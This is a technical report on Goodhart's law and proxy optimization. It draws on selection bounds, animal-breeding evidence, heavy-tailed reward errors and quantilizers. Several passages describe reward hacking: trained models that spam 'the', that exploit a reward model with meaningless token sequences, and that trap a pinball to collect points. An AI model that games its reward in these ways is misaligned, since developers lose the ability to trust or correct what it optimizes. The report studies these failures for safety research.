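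The more serious difficulty is knowing σ, which has to describe the error even at extreme values that hardly ever occur in an ordinary sample from the baseline. Someone could check a thousand answers, find well-behaved errors, and still be wrong about the one answer in a million that 20 bits of selection would find. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that bounds based on KL divergence can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed.

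### How far a winner's score overstates its worth

Russo and Zou studied a different question, which is how much weaker a data analyst should expect a result to be in a repeat study after choosing it for its strength. For example, suppose a researcher measures the activity of 2,000 genes in the blood of 1,000 people and reports the gene that correlates most strongly with weight change. If someone repeats the study, that gene's correlation will probably be weaker, because chance helped make it the strongest in the first study.

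Let φᵢ be candidate i's score in this study and μᵢ its true value, defined as its average score over many repetitions. T is the candidate that the researcher picks. If every φᵢ − μᵢ is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, then

|average of (φ_T − μ_T)| ≤ σ√(2·I(T; φ)).

I(T; φ) is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the full list of scores. It measures how much the choice depends on the noise in this particular study.

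If all candidates are equally good and the researcher picks the highest of m independent scores, the choice depends entirely on noise and the mutual information is ln m. For 1,000 candidates with normal scores, the limit is 3.72σ, and the highest score overstates its candidate's true value by 3.24σ on average. If the researcher instead picks at random from the top m₀ candidates, the limit is σ√(2 ln(m/m₀)). For the top 1 in 2^b, this equals the earlier 1.18√b, and Russo and Zou prove that the actual overstatement approaches it as m and m₀ grow.

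Mutual information can be much smaller than the number of bits of selection. If one gene has a far stronger effect than the rest, nearly every repetition of the study will pick it. The researcher still keeps one candidate out of thousands, but the choice hardly depends on noise, so the reported value is nearly unbiased. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 candidates, only one of which had a real effect, and found that the overstatement shrank as they increased that effect from one to four standard deviations.

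The bias also depends on the selection criterion. Many researchers discard genes whose activity barely varies from person to person. In normally distributed data, a gene's sample variance is independent of its sample average, so picking the gene with the highest variance doesn't bias its reported average, however many genes are compared.

Adding randomness to the selection also reduces the overstatement. Russo and Zou tried picking candidates with probabilities that rise exponentially with their scores, which is also how KL-penalized training reweights a model's answers. They simulated 1,000 candidates with real effects and 100,000 with none. Random picking always gave less inflated values than taking the 100 highest scores. It was about as accurate at finding real effects when they were strong, but less accurate when they were moderate.

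An analyst who returns to the same data many times can add up the information used at each step and stop when the total reaches a limit set in advance. The error after k adaptive questions can grow as √k, but adding a suitable amount of noise to every answer limits the growth to at most the fourth root of k.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose all the scores are independent, and the first gene's score determines which of the other genes the researcher reports. The choice then reveals a lot about the first gene's score, so the mutual information is large, but the reported gene's score isn't inflated.

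The definition of "true value" is a bigger limitation for someone selecting on a proxy. A grader that overrates long answers will overrate them again if it rescores them. That error is part of μᵢ, so the theorem's bound doesn't include it. If a repetition means training a new grader on fresh data, some of these errors will change and count as noise, but errors that every such grader shares are still left out.

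### The breeder's equation

Breeders select animals on what they can measure and care about what the offspring inherit. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, write the expected change per generation as

response = i · ρ · σ_A.

The intensity i is the i(b) of the normal model. An animal's breeding value is the heritable part of a trait, and σ_A is the standard deviation of breeding values. The accuracy ρ is the correlation between the selection criterion and the breeding value. The breeder's equation is therefore r · i(b), with ρ as r, multiplied by σ_A to give the result in the trait's units, such as kilograms or eggs.

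A trait that nobody selects on can change as well. Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, give the expected change in trait 2 when breeders select on trait 1:

correlated response = i · h₁ · h₂ · r_G · σ₂.

Here h₁² and h₂² are the heritabilities, the shares of variation in the two traits that come from breeding values. σ₂ is the standard deviation of trait 2, and r_G is the genetic correlation, the correlation between the two traits' breeding values. With heritabilities of 0.25, a genetic correlation of 0.6 and selection of the top eighth, trait 2 should rise by 1.65 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about a quarter of a standard deviation per generation. If r_G is negative, trait 2 should fall.

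The fall in fertility among American dairy cattle under selection for milk is a well-documented example. From 1964 to 2004, breeders selected Holstein cows mainly for milk, and the average annual yield rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, while the time a cow needed to conceive increased by about 30 days. In *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019) could rule out changes in feed and housing as the main cause, because the University of Minnesota had kept an unselected line since 1964 under the same conditions as a selected one. Neither milk yield nor fertility changed in the unselected line.

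Ma and colleagues found that about 40% of the genetic markers they examined had changed in frequency by at least 10 percentage points. The regions under selection included 198 genes with known roles in fertility. In those regions, variants that raised milk yield tended to lower the pregnancy rate, more so than in the genome as a whole.

The trends in milk and fertility were both almost straight lines for 40 years, as the formula predicts for a steady negative genetic correlation. Under the formula, fertility declines from the beginning, not after a particular number of bits. Whether the overall target fell depends on how much a farmer values fertility compared with milk. Breeders could hardly have acted on the decline through their usual rankings, since the national genetic evaluation didn't include pregnancy rate until 2003.

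### Hens and quail

*Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) reviews earlier experiments in which researchers selected individual hens, housed in groups, for higher egg production. Annual egg production fell, and more hens died from feather pecking and cannibalism. A hen may lay more eggs by taking food from her cage mates or injuring them, so her own egg count is a poor proxy for the output of the cage.

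In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) caged the daughters of each rooster together, then selected or rejected the whole family. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, and eggs per hen originally housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. Muir and colleagues conclude that individual and group productivity had a negative genetic correlation. Selecting individual hens more strictly would therefore have reduced group productivity further.

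The quail experiment tested how much the correlation matters when the strength of selection stays the same. Muir and colleagues selected two lines for body weight at 43 days, with 16 birds per cage. In one line the cage mates were half-siblings or closer, and in the other they were from different families. Both lines had the same selection intensity, feed and space. After 17 rounds, the line in family cages had gained 1.30 g per round, compared with 0.13 g for the line in mixed cages. Mortality was also lower in the family-caged line (6.6% against 8.5%).

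The breeder's equation explains most of this tenfold difference. The proxy is a bird's own weight. The target is the bird's total breeding value, which adds its genetic effects on its 15 cage mates to the effect on itself. Muir and colleagues estimated a variance of 24.6 for birds' genetic effects on their own weight, a variance of 1.04 for their effects on each cage mate, and a covariance of −1.2 between the two. Among unrelated birds, the covariance between proxy and target is

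24.6 + 15 × (−1.2) = 6.6,

so the harm to cage mates cancels nearly three quarters of the direct benefit. Dividing by the standard deviations gives a correlation of only 0.03. Among half-siblings, a bird that grows well has probably done so in the company of relatives with similar genes, so its weight also reflects how those genes affect others. The formula by Ellen and colleagues then gives a correlation of about 0.28, eight times as high. The comparison is approximate, because the experiment ranked birds by an estimate that included their relatives' weights.

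Both lines underwent the same number of bits of selection on the same trait. Putting the birds in different cages made the proxy much better, even though the researchers measured the same thing. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* (2017) reports that in an earlier quail experiment without this precaution, 23 rounds of selection on birds' direct genetic effects alone didn't raise their weight, while mortality increased.

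### How long the predictions last

The normal model describes a single round of selection from a fixed pool. Breeding produces a new pool each generation, which allows much larger gains. With a heritability of 0.5, keeping the better half of the animals raises the next generation's average by 0.4 standard deviations. If the spread stayed the same, ten generations would add 4 standard deviations, compared with 1.7 from a single 10-bit selection followed by one round of breeding. As in MacKay's model, the total KL divergence can exceed the sum of the selection applied in each generation. The square-root limit holds only for the total divergence.

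Renewing the pool can also change the correlation between proxy and target. The geneticist D. S. Falconer selected some lines of mice for growth on a rich diet and others for growth on a poor one. In every generation he raised some of the animals on the other diet, so he could calculate the genetic correlation between the two kinds of growth in two ways. Bohren and colleagues report that the two estimates agreed for the first four generations, at 0.67 and 0.65, but were 1.25 and −0.02 for generations 5 to 13.

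A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the value of 1.25 means the starting description of the population no longer fit. The value of −0.02 means selection for growth on one diet had practically stopped improving growth on the other. That counts as proxy failure under this report's definition, and it followed several generations in which the proxy had worked as predicted.

Bohren and colleagues used a computer model to study how such shifts arise. In one version, one gene raises both traits, another raises trait 1 but lowers trait 2, and each trait also has one gene of its own. All effects are the same size and add up. The variants that raise trait 1 start at a frequency of 50%, except for the one that lowers trait 2, which starts at 20%. The top 40% reproduce in each of nine generations, which is 1.3 bits of selection per generation.

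At the start, the genetic correlation is weakly positive (0.14), so trait 1 looks like a poor but usable proxy for trait 2. By the model's formulas, selecting on trait 1 raises trait 2 slightly for two generations, because the variant that helps both traits spreads faster than the rarer one that lowers trait 2. Then the helpful variant approaches 100% and can't spread much further, while the harmful one is spreading faster and faster. After nine generations, trait 1 has risen by 2.28 standard deviations and trait 2 has fallen to 0.39 below its starting level.

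This model has a stretch of overoptimization without any extreme errors. A breeder who measured the correlation accurately in the first generation would have predicted the wrong direction for the whole period. To predict correctly, the breeder would have needed to know which genes produced the correlation and how common each variant was.

Predictions for the trait under selection are less fragile. Many genes make positive contributions to a trait's variance, so the total changes slowly. A covariance is often the small difference between large positive and negative contributions, so a modest change in either can reverse its sign. Bohren and colleagues conclude that predictions of correlated responses stay valid for a much shorter time than predictions of direct ones. But in fruit flies selected for wing or thorax length, the correlation measured at the start agreed well with the later responses.

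Selecting for two traits at once should make the genetic correlation between them more negative over time. Variants that improve both traits spread first and stop contributing to the variation. As *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* (2022) explains, the remaining variation comes mostly from variants that help one trait at the other's expense.

For a long time, commercial breeding was slow enough that such shifts caused little trouble. *The long-term effects of genomic selection* (2022) notes that genetic variation and rates of gain stayed stable for many generations while breeders relied on pedigrees. Most breeders now choose young animals by thousands of DNA markers, which has doubled the annual gain in some programs. *Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices using predictivity* (2025) reports that, after this change, the heritability of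 a growth trait in one commercial pig population halved within a few years, and the trait's negative correlation with a fitness trait became 50% stronger. A likely reason, given in *Emerging issues in genomic selection* (2021), is that gene frequencies now change faster.

Two simulations from 2026 show that a trait can either decline or improve as its correlation with another trait falls. In *Genetic parameters via predictivity in large populations under strong genomic selection*, strong selection for a production trait reduced its correlation with fitness, and fitness declined. In one scenario of *SNP-based selection strategies reveal antagonistic and favorable genetic architectures*, every gene had favorable effects on both milk and fertility. The correlation between the two traits fell from about 0.65 to 0.34 over 50 generations, but the genetic value for fertility rose from 244 to 689.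 Bohren and colleagues recommended re-estimating the correlations every generation, and the pig data suggest this advice has become more important as selection has sped up.

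## Why rare, extreme errors break the link

In the normal model, an error of ten standard deviations has a probability below 10⁻²³. Many real quantities, such as financial returns, have heavy tails instead, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that with a heavy-tailed error, a model can reach any average proxy score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the target has light tails, its average stays at the baseline. "Catastrophic" here means that the optimization failed to improve the target, not that it made the target worse.

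### A large gain in score for a fraction of a bit

Suppose the error X exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t ≥ 1. The average error is then 2. About one answer in 100 million has an error above 10,000, and the average error among those answers is 20,000.

Now raise the probability of these answers from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³ and make everything else 0.1% less likely. The average error rises by about 10⁻³ × 20,000, or 20. The KL divergence has one term for each of the two groups:

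D = 10⁻³ · log₂(10⁻³/10⁻⁸) + 0.999 · log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.0166 − 0.0014 ≈ 0.015 bits.

The logarithm for the extreme answers is large, at 16.6 bits, but it counts for only one answer in a thousand. Moving the threshold further out makes the same gain even cheaper:

| Errors above | Probability before | Probability after | Rise in average error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | 20 | 0.015 bits |
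| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 0.0002 bits |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 20 | 0.000003 bits |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | 200 | 0.0000004 bits |

The general proof raises the probability of an error above t to c/t, for some constant c. Since those errors are all larger than t, the average rises by at least about c. The cost is roughly

(c/t) · ln(1/P(X > t)) nats.

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the number of bits needed for the gain shrinks toward zero as t increases. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, and the number of bits levels off. With a normal tail, the logarithm grows as t², so raising the threshold increases the number of bits needed. For a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the limit σ√(2D) from the previous section shows that raising the average by 20 takes at least 200 nats, or about 289 bits.

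The same limit keeps the target's average close to its original value. If the target is normal, 0.015 bits can change its average by at most 0.15 standard deviations, and 0.0002 bits by at most 0.02. Kwa and colleagues prove a version of this for every light-tailed target, whether or not the error is independent of it.

The same construction works for language models. It multiplies each text's probability by a factor that depends only on the text's score. Texts with equal scores keep their relative frequencies, so by the chain rule, the divergence between the old and new distributions of texts equals the divergence between the old and new distributions of scores. A model can produce the new distribution one token at a time by giving each next token its conditional probability under that distribution. With the values in the first row of the table, such a model gives ordinary answers 999 times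 out of 1,000, so someone who reads 100 of its answers has about a 90% chance of seeing only ordinary ones.

### Whether training would find such a model

The theorem shows that these models exist, but it doesn't show that training leads to them. With heavy-tailed scores, the average of exp(U/β) is infinite, so the formula for the best KL-penalized model has no solution, and for any model there is another that does better on the penalized objective. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a penalty would more likely keep increasing both the score and the divergence, and the target might increase with them.

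They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value. A model can then raise its average score by making its extreme answers more extreme, but it has to use less divergence elsewhere, either by giving extreme answers less often or by giving up improvements in its ordinary answers. Once the extreme answers supply most of the average score, the model loses less by giving up quality in the ordinary ones.

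To see whether something like this can happen, they trained a model with 1 billion parameters and adjusted the penalty to keep the KL divergence near a set value. The target was a reward model's score, and the proxy was that score plus a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often "the" appeared. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but contained "the" more often than usual. Later, the proxy score passed one billion and the model wrote long strings of "the". This failure differs from the one in the theorem, where nearly all answers stay normal. The bonus was also artificial, and limiting the size of rewards would have prevented the result.

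Best-of-n sampling cannot single out a few extreme answers with so few bits, because it multiplies an answer's probability by at most n. Raising the event's probability from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³ takes 100,000 samples, or about 15 bits instead of 0.015. Most of the extra bits arise because sampling also changes how often every other answer appears.

### What light tails guarantee

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the target and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the target has no upper limit, then the average target grows without limit as the penalty β approaches zero.

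When the errors have tails lighter than exponential, optimal training multiplies an answer's probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the two factors act separately, so the target ends up with the same distribution as if the developer had rewarded V alone. For a normal target with a standard deviation of 1, the average rises by 1/β, however large the errors are. Larger errors only move the model further from its baseline for the same gain.

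Two parallel theorems cover truncation selection, which keeps only the candidates whose proxy score is at least a threshold t. Both assume that the error is independent of the target. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and the target's tail is lighter by somewhat more than a factor of t, the average target among the survivors returns to its baseline as t increases. If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, the average target grows without limit, provided the target has a finite average and no upper bound.

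Whether selection improves the target depends on how much a higher target value, V, helps an answer pass the threshold. If the error X has P(X > t) = 1/t² and the threshold is 1,000, an answer with V = 0 needs an error above 1,000 to pass. An answer with V = 3 needs an error above 997, which is only 0.6% more likely. The answers that pass are therefore almost a random sample with respect to V. If the error is instead standard normal and the threshold is 10, an answer with V = 3 is more than 100 billion times as likely to pass as one with V = 0.

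The target can also be simple correctness, with V = 1 for a right answer and V = 0 for a wrong one. If half the answers are right at baseline, the share of right answers among the survivors is as follows:

| Selection | Error with P(X > t) = 1/t² | Standard normal error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 bits | 80% | 64% |
| 4.3 bits | 61% | 90% |
| 6.5 bits | 55% | 95% |
| 13.3 bits | 50.5% | 99% |

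The heavy-tailed grader is better under light selection, because three quarters of its errors lie between 1 and 2, so they barely change the ranking. Someone who compared the two graders at one bit or less would choose the one that does worse under heavy selection.

Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples, mostly with errors whose standard deviation was half that of the target. When the error was normal, the target kept rising as n grew. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, the target peaked at around 100 to 1,000 samples (5 to 9 bits) in five of six cases, and much later in the sixth. With an extremely heavy-tailed error (a Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance), the target never rose noticeably.

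A heavy tail can also be too mild to matter at realistic levels of selection. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) simulated errors from Student's t-distribution, which is always heavy-tailed but gets closer to normal as its degrees of freedom increase. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the target peaked and declined within 512 samples (7.6 bits). With 30, it was still rising at 512 samples, although in theory it must eventually return to baseline. A higher correlation between proxy and target delayed and softened the decline but didn't prevent it.

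### Errors that depend on the target

Independence is a strong assumption, because a grader may judge competent answers accurately but strange ones erratically, or may overrate the features that make an answer bad. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appear light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues had found overoptimization in reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is dependence between error and quality, since answers with large errors may have features that people dislike.

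The paper also shows that a natural way to weaken the assumption fails. Let the target be standard normal, and let the error be normal with a variance of 4 for targets between −1 and 1 and zero for all others. The proxy is unbiased at every value of the target, and its errors always have light tails, yet the average target stays bounded as the score rises. A score of 10 could come from an answer worth 10, but it comes far more often from a mediocre answer with an error of about 9. The average approaches 1, not 0 as the paper says, because the best of the mediocre answers need the smallest errors to reach a high score. If the error had a variance of 4 everywhere, the average would grow without limit, so making the grader perfect for the best answers prevents that growth.

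Gui and colleagues prove a more general version for bounded targets. When errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on the target, stronger selection converges on the target value where errors vary most. If errors vary most for the worst answers, best-of-n eventually does worse than choosing at random. In one simulated case where this happened, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

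For right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the trouble starts. Suppose the scores of right answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest score among n draws grows roughly as the mean plus σ√(2 ln n). If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, the best wrong answer catches up at about

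n\* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If the means differ by 1 and σ_c = 1, n\* is about 260 samples (6.6 bits) when σ_w = 1.3 and about 270,000 samples (16.6 bits) when σ_w = 1.2. In this example, an error of 0.1 in measuring the spread σ_w changes the predicted turning point by 10 bits.

When the error depends on the target, selection can also make the outcome far worse than the baseline. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of the target, but a heavier tail at lower values. As selection gets stronger, the average target value falls without limit. A developer who checked the mean and variance of the grader's error at every level of quality would not detect the problem.

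### Benign, weak and strong regimes

El-Mhamdi and his co-authors sort such cases by what happens under ever stronger selection. Between the benign case, where only the correlation fades, and the strong one, where the target falls to its minimum, Majka and El-Mhamdi place a weak case, where the average target stays below some level short of its maximum. When the error is independent, the regime depends mainly on which of the two has the heavier tail:

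| Target | Error | What happens to the average target | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Rises without limit | Benign |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Levels off below 1 | Weak |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then returns to baseline | Weak |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Rises without limit, and the correlation approaches 1 | None |

The exponential distribution is on the border between light-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions. If the error is exponential and averages 0.1, the average target reaches 0.9 after 3.3 bits and then stays there. Exponential errors are memoryless, which means that whatever value the error has exceeded, the expected excess over that value is the same. Past a certain point, raising the threshold increases only the error.

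El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a limit on selection. When errors follow a power law, keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and target, can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top 48%, or about 1 bit of selection. At 0.99 it is 2.8 bits, and keeping only the top 1% (6.6 bits) requires a correlation of 0.99995.

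This rule is close to what a theory of bits and proxy failure should provide, but it holds only for particular distributions. In one of the paper's examples, the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the target's, so the rule sets the limit at 8 bits. With a uniform target, the correlation turns negative at around 7 bits, near that limit. With a power-law target, whose tail is still lighter than the error's, the harmful effect appears only at about 22 bits, and with normal distributions it never appears.

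Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the classification to errors that depend on the target. If the target and error are both normal and the target has the larger variance, the regime is benign whatever their correlation. Their second case, which falls in the strong regime, has an exponential target with a mean of 1 and a power-law error that tends to be largest when the target is small. As the threshold rises, the target falls toward zero, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. So knowing which of the two has the heavier tail is not enough to predict how quickly the target falls.

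The surprising effect of the tail disappears when selection is measured in bits. In this example, the fraction of candidates above a high threshold shrinks at the same rate as the average target. Each additional bit halves that fraction, so it also halves the average target, whatever the error's exponent. Changing the exponent only raises every error to some power, which doesn't change their order.

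Truncation and best-of-n depend only on the order of the scores, as Gui and colleagues point out. Taking the logarithm of a positive, heavy-tailed proxy score makes its tail much lighter but doesn't change which answer wins. KL-penalized training also depends on the scale of the scores, because it maximizes their average. Zhang and colleagues raised a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th and 10th power, keeping their signs, which preserved every ranking but made the tails much heavier. When they trained on these scores with a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's score for the answers rose at first and later collapsed.

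Compressing or capping the scores can therefore protect this kind of training, but it has a drawback when the target itself is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose capped rewards leave it no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

### From tails to a limit on AI optimization

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use these regimes to argue for a "principled limit" on optimizing general-purpose AI. No formal objective captures everything developers want, so some error is inevitable. A good outcome requires the error to have a lighter tail than the target, but developers can't check this because they can't write down the true target. The paper concludes that the strong regime is a plausible default and that developers should stop optimizing early or restrict the model's capacity, because they can't locate the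 breaking point in advance.

The claim about the breaking point is well supported. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of answers can rule out a decline when selecting from a larger set, because two graders can agree on every observed answer and differ only on the top millionth. In the examples above, the breaking point also ranges from less than 1 bit to 22 bits, or does not occur at all.

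The case for the strong regime as the default is much weaker. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions. Their reason to expect heavy tails is that the error can grow in the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. But many directions alone don't produce a heavy tail, since the sum of many small, independent errors is close to normal. In these theorems, an error that is independent of the target only returns the target to its baseline, even if the error's tail is very heavy. The target can fall below its baseline only if the two are dependent, and then comparing their tails isn't enough to determine the outcome. Light tails don't guarantee safety either, as the normal errors with unequal spreads show.

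A limit on optimization would also need a suitable unit. A cap on KL divergence would fail in the case that worries Maier and colleagues, because a heavy-tailed error allows the proxy score to rise by any amount with almost no divergence.

### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They had both models score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The smaller model's scores were close to normal. Starling's had a somewhat heavier tail, but it was unclear whether the tail was heavy in the technical sense. For a more realistic baseline, they had Starling score 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 2, and those scores looked approximately normal.

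Random sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so the researchers also used an algorithm that repeatedly replaced tokens in a text to raise Starling's score. The best text it found scored 2.24, while Llama's texts averaged 0.33. Llama would write that text with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A model that wrote it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average score, and its KL divergence from Llama would be 13.4 nats, or 19 bits. In the worked example with the heavy-tailed error, a divergence of 0.015 bits gave a gain of 20.

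This is good evidence against the kind of failure that takes the least optimization in these two models, but the measurements are of the score U, not the error X. A heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed target could cancel out in the score, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. A sample of 16,000 texts can't show events much rarer than 1 in 16,000, which is about 14 bits, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The results also don't show whether the errors are independent of the target.

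Tail heaviness is also hard to estimate. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, notes that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a tail distribution nor checked whether their estimates held at different thresholds. Zhou's own tests used a toxicity classifier instead of a reward model. Adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to change the tail index, a measure of heaviness, by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but by only 0.009 with 30,000. The classifier's probabilities also appeared to have very heavy tails, with an index around 1. After Zhou converted them to log-odds, which are unbounded, the index was close to zero or slightly negative, which means a light tail.

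In more recent work, researchers mostly agree that reward scores have light tails on ordinary text. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) models the scores for each prompt as a mixture of two normal distributions and presents evidence that this is reasonable. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on the kind of prompts those models were built for.

A light upper tail in a reward model's scores at the start of training doesn't guarantee a light tail later, because training changes which texts the reward model scores. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to exploit a current reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, by feeding it sequences of tokens that needn't form meaningful text. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has. Skywork's score kept rising as the KL divergence increased, while the score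 from a separate reward model rose and then fell. The effect may be weaker in ordinary training, because this attack was deliberate and Skywork scored the responses without their prompts.

Yano and colleagues found a more common problem. They scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, using six reward models, most of them near the top of a leading benchmark. Right answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had the larger variance. In their theory, this larger variance is enough to make best-of-n fail eventually, even if the scores are normally distributed. As n grew, accuracy declined in some of their tests and leveled off or improved slowly in others.

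Gui and colleagues found fewer failures. In public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering math, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following, declines were rare and occurred only in coding. They also tested four reward models on math problems with 256 answers each, and none showed a significant decline when given both the question and the answer. When one model was given only the answers, accuracy on the harder problems peaked at best-of-4 and fell by 6 percentage points by best-of-256. The decline disappeared when they masked the question's content but kept the usual format, so the unfamiliar format may have mattered more than the missing information.

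The two results are compatible because they cover different amounts of selection. Best-of-32 applies at most 3.6 bits and best-of-256 at most 6.6, while a pool of 10,000 answers allows up to 11.8. None of these pools is large enough to reach the roughly 14 bits at which the target began to fall in OpenAI's reinforcement learning.

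## Stricter measures that limit the harm

KL divergence is an average, so a huge increase in the probability of a rare outcome barely raises it. In the previous section's heavy-tailed example, making one group of answers 100,000 times as likely took only 0.015 bits.

The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, gives large ratios more weight:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log₂ Σ P(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)]^(α−1).

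As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At order 2 it equals log₂(1 + χ²), where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of P/Q over the selected distribution, minus 1. As α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the single largest ratio. The same heavy-tailed example looks very different under the three measures:

| Errors above | Rise in average error | KL divergence | Order 2 | Largest ratio |
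|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 20 | 0.015 bits | 6.7 bits | 16.6 bits |
| 10⁶ | 20 | 0.0002 bits | 6.7 bits | 23.3 bits |
| 10⁸ | 20 | 0.000003 bits | 6.7 bits | 29.9 bits |

The measures agree for truncation selection because every survivor becomes exactly 2^b times as likely, so the divergence is b bits at every order. They differ somewhat for best-of-64, which has 4.6 bits of KL divergence, 5.0 bits at order 2 and 6 bits for the largest ratio.

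### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the "quantilizer", an agent that limits the largest ratio. It starts from a baseline distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top 1/2^b. According to MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), picking from the top tenth makes the expected harm at most 10 times the baseline's, and picking from the top hundredth makes it at most 100 times.

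The proof takes two lines. Let c(a) be any cost of action a that is never negative. No action becomes more than 2^b times as likely as it was, so P(a) ≤ 2^b · Q(a). Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ P(a) · c(a) ≤ 2^b · Σ Q(a) · c(a).

The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is. Suppose one in a million of the plans that human traders would propose would cause a market crash that does $1 billion in damage, an average of $1,000 per plan. A quantilizer that applies 10 bits of selection picks such a plan at most 0.1% of the time, so the expected damage is at most about $1 million. If crashes are profitable, an agent that simply maximizes profit might cause one every time.

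A quantilizer achieves the highest average proxy score of any rule with the same guarantee. If a rule makes any action more than 2^b times as likely, the guarantee fails when only that action causes harm. The best a rule can do without exceeding that factor is to make the highest-scoring actions 2^b times as likely until the probabilities add up to 1, as a quantilizer does.

The guarantee becomes useless once the limit reaches the worst possible harm. That takes 20 bits in the trading example, but only 2 bits for a model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong, since four times 25% is 100%. The limit also grows quickly when an agent makes many choices whose effects combine. Ten choices, each from the top eighth, can make a particular sequence 8¹⁰ (about a billion) times as likely as it is under the baseline. MIRI acknowledged in its announcement that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games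 and depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that the method probably wouldn't make language models much more useful. Each additional bit of optimization roughly doubles the number of samples needed, so developers would probably gain more from a bigger model or longer training. They could instead use the actions of very capable agents as the baseline, but that baseline would itself be riskier.

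The proof also requires that the cost is never negative. If the cost is the proxy's error X = U − V, the proxy may overrate an action but never underrate it. If the average error at baseline is k, the average target after selection is then at least the average proxy score minus 2^b · k. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares this guarantee with those of other strategies. If the proxy can overrate actions without limit but underrate them only up to a limit, quantilizers have the best guarantee. If only the overrating has a limit, either maximizing the proxy or imitating the baseline has a better one. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee, because large underestimates elsewhere can hide large overestimates among the top actions.

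Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with poor proxies. A car was rewarded for moving right instead of for reaching the finish, and a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward. In video pinball, an agent could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The baselines were 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded human attempts, respectively.

Agents trained to maximize the proxy gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than those agents. But the quantilizers substantially improved on plain imitation only in the hopping task, using the top 1% of attempts (6.6 bits). In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. A lack of data may partly explain these results, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four games.

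### A guarantee from the correlation

Quantilizers protect against unknown harms but don't guarantee any gain. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves a lower bound on the target's gain that depends on the chi-squared divergence and on the correlation r between proxy and target under the baseline.

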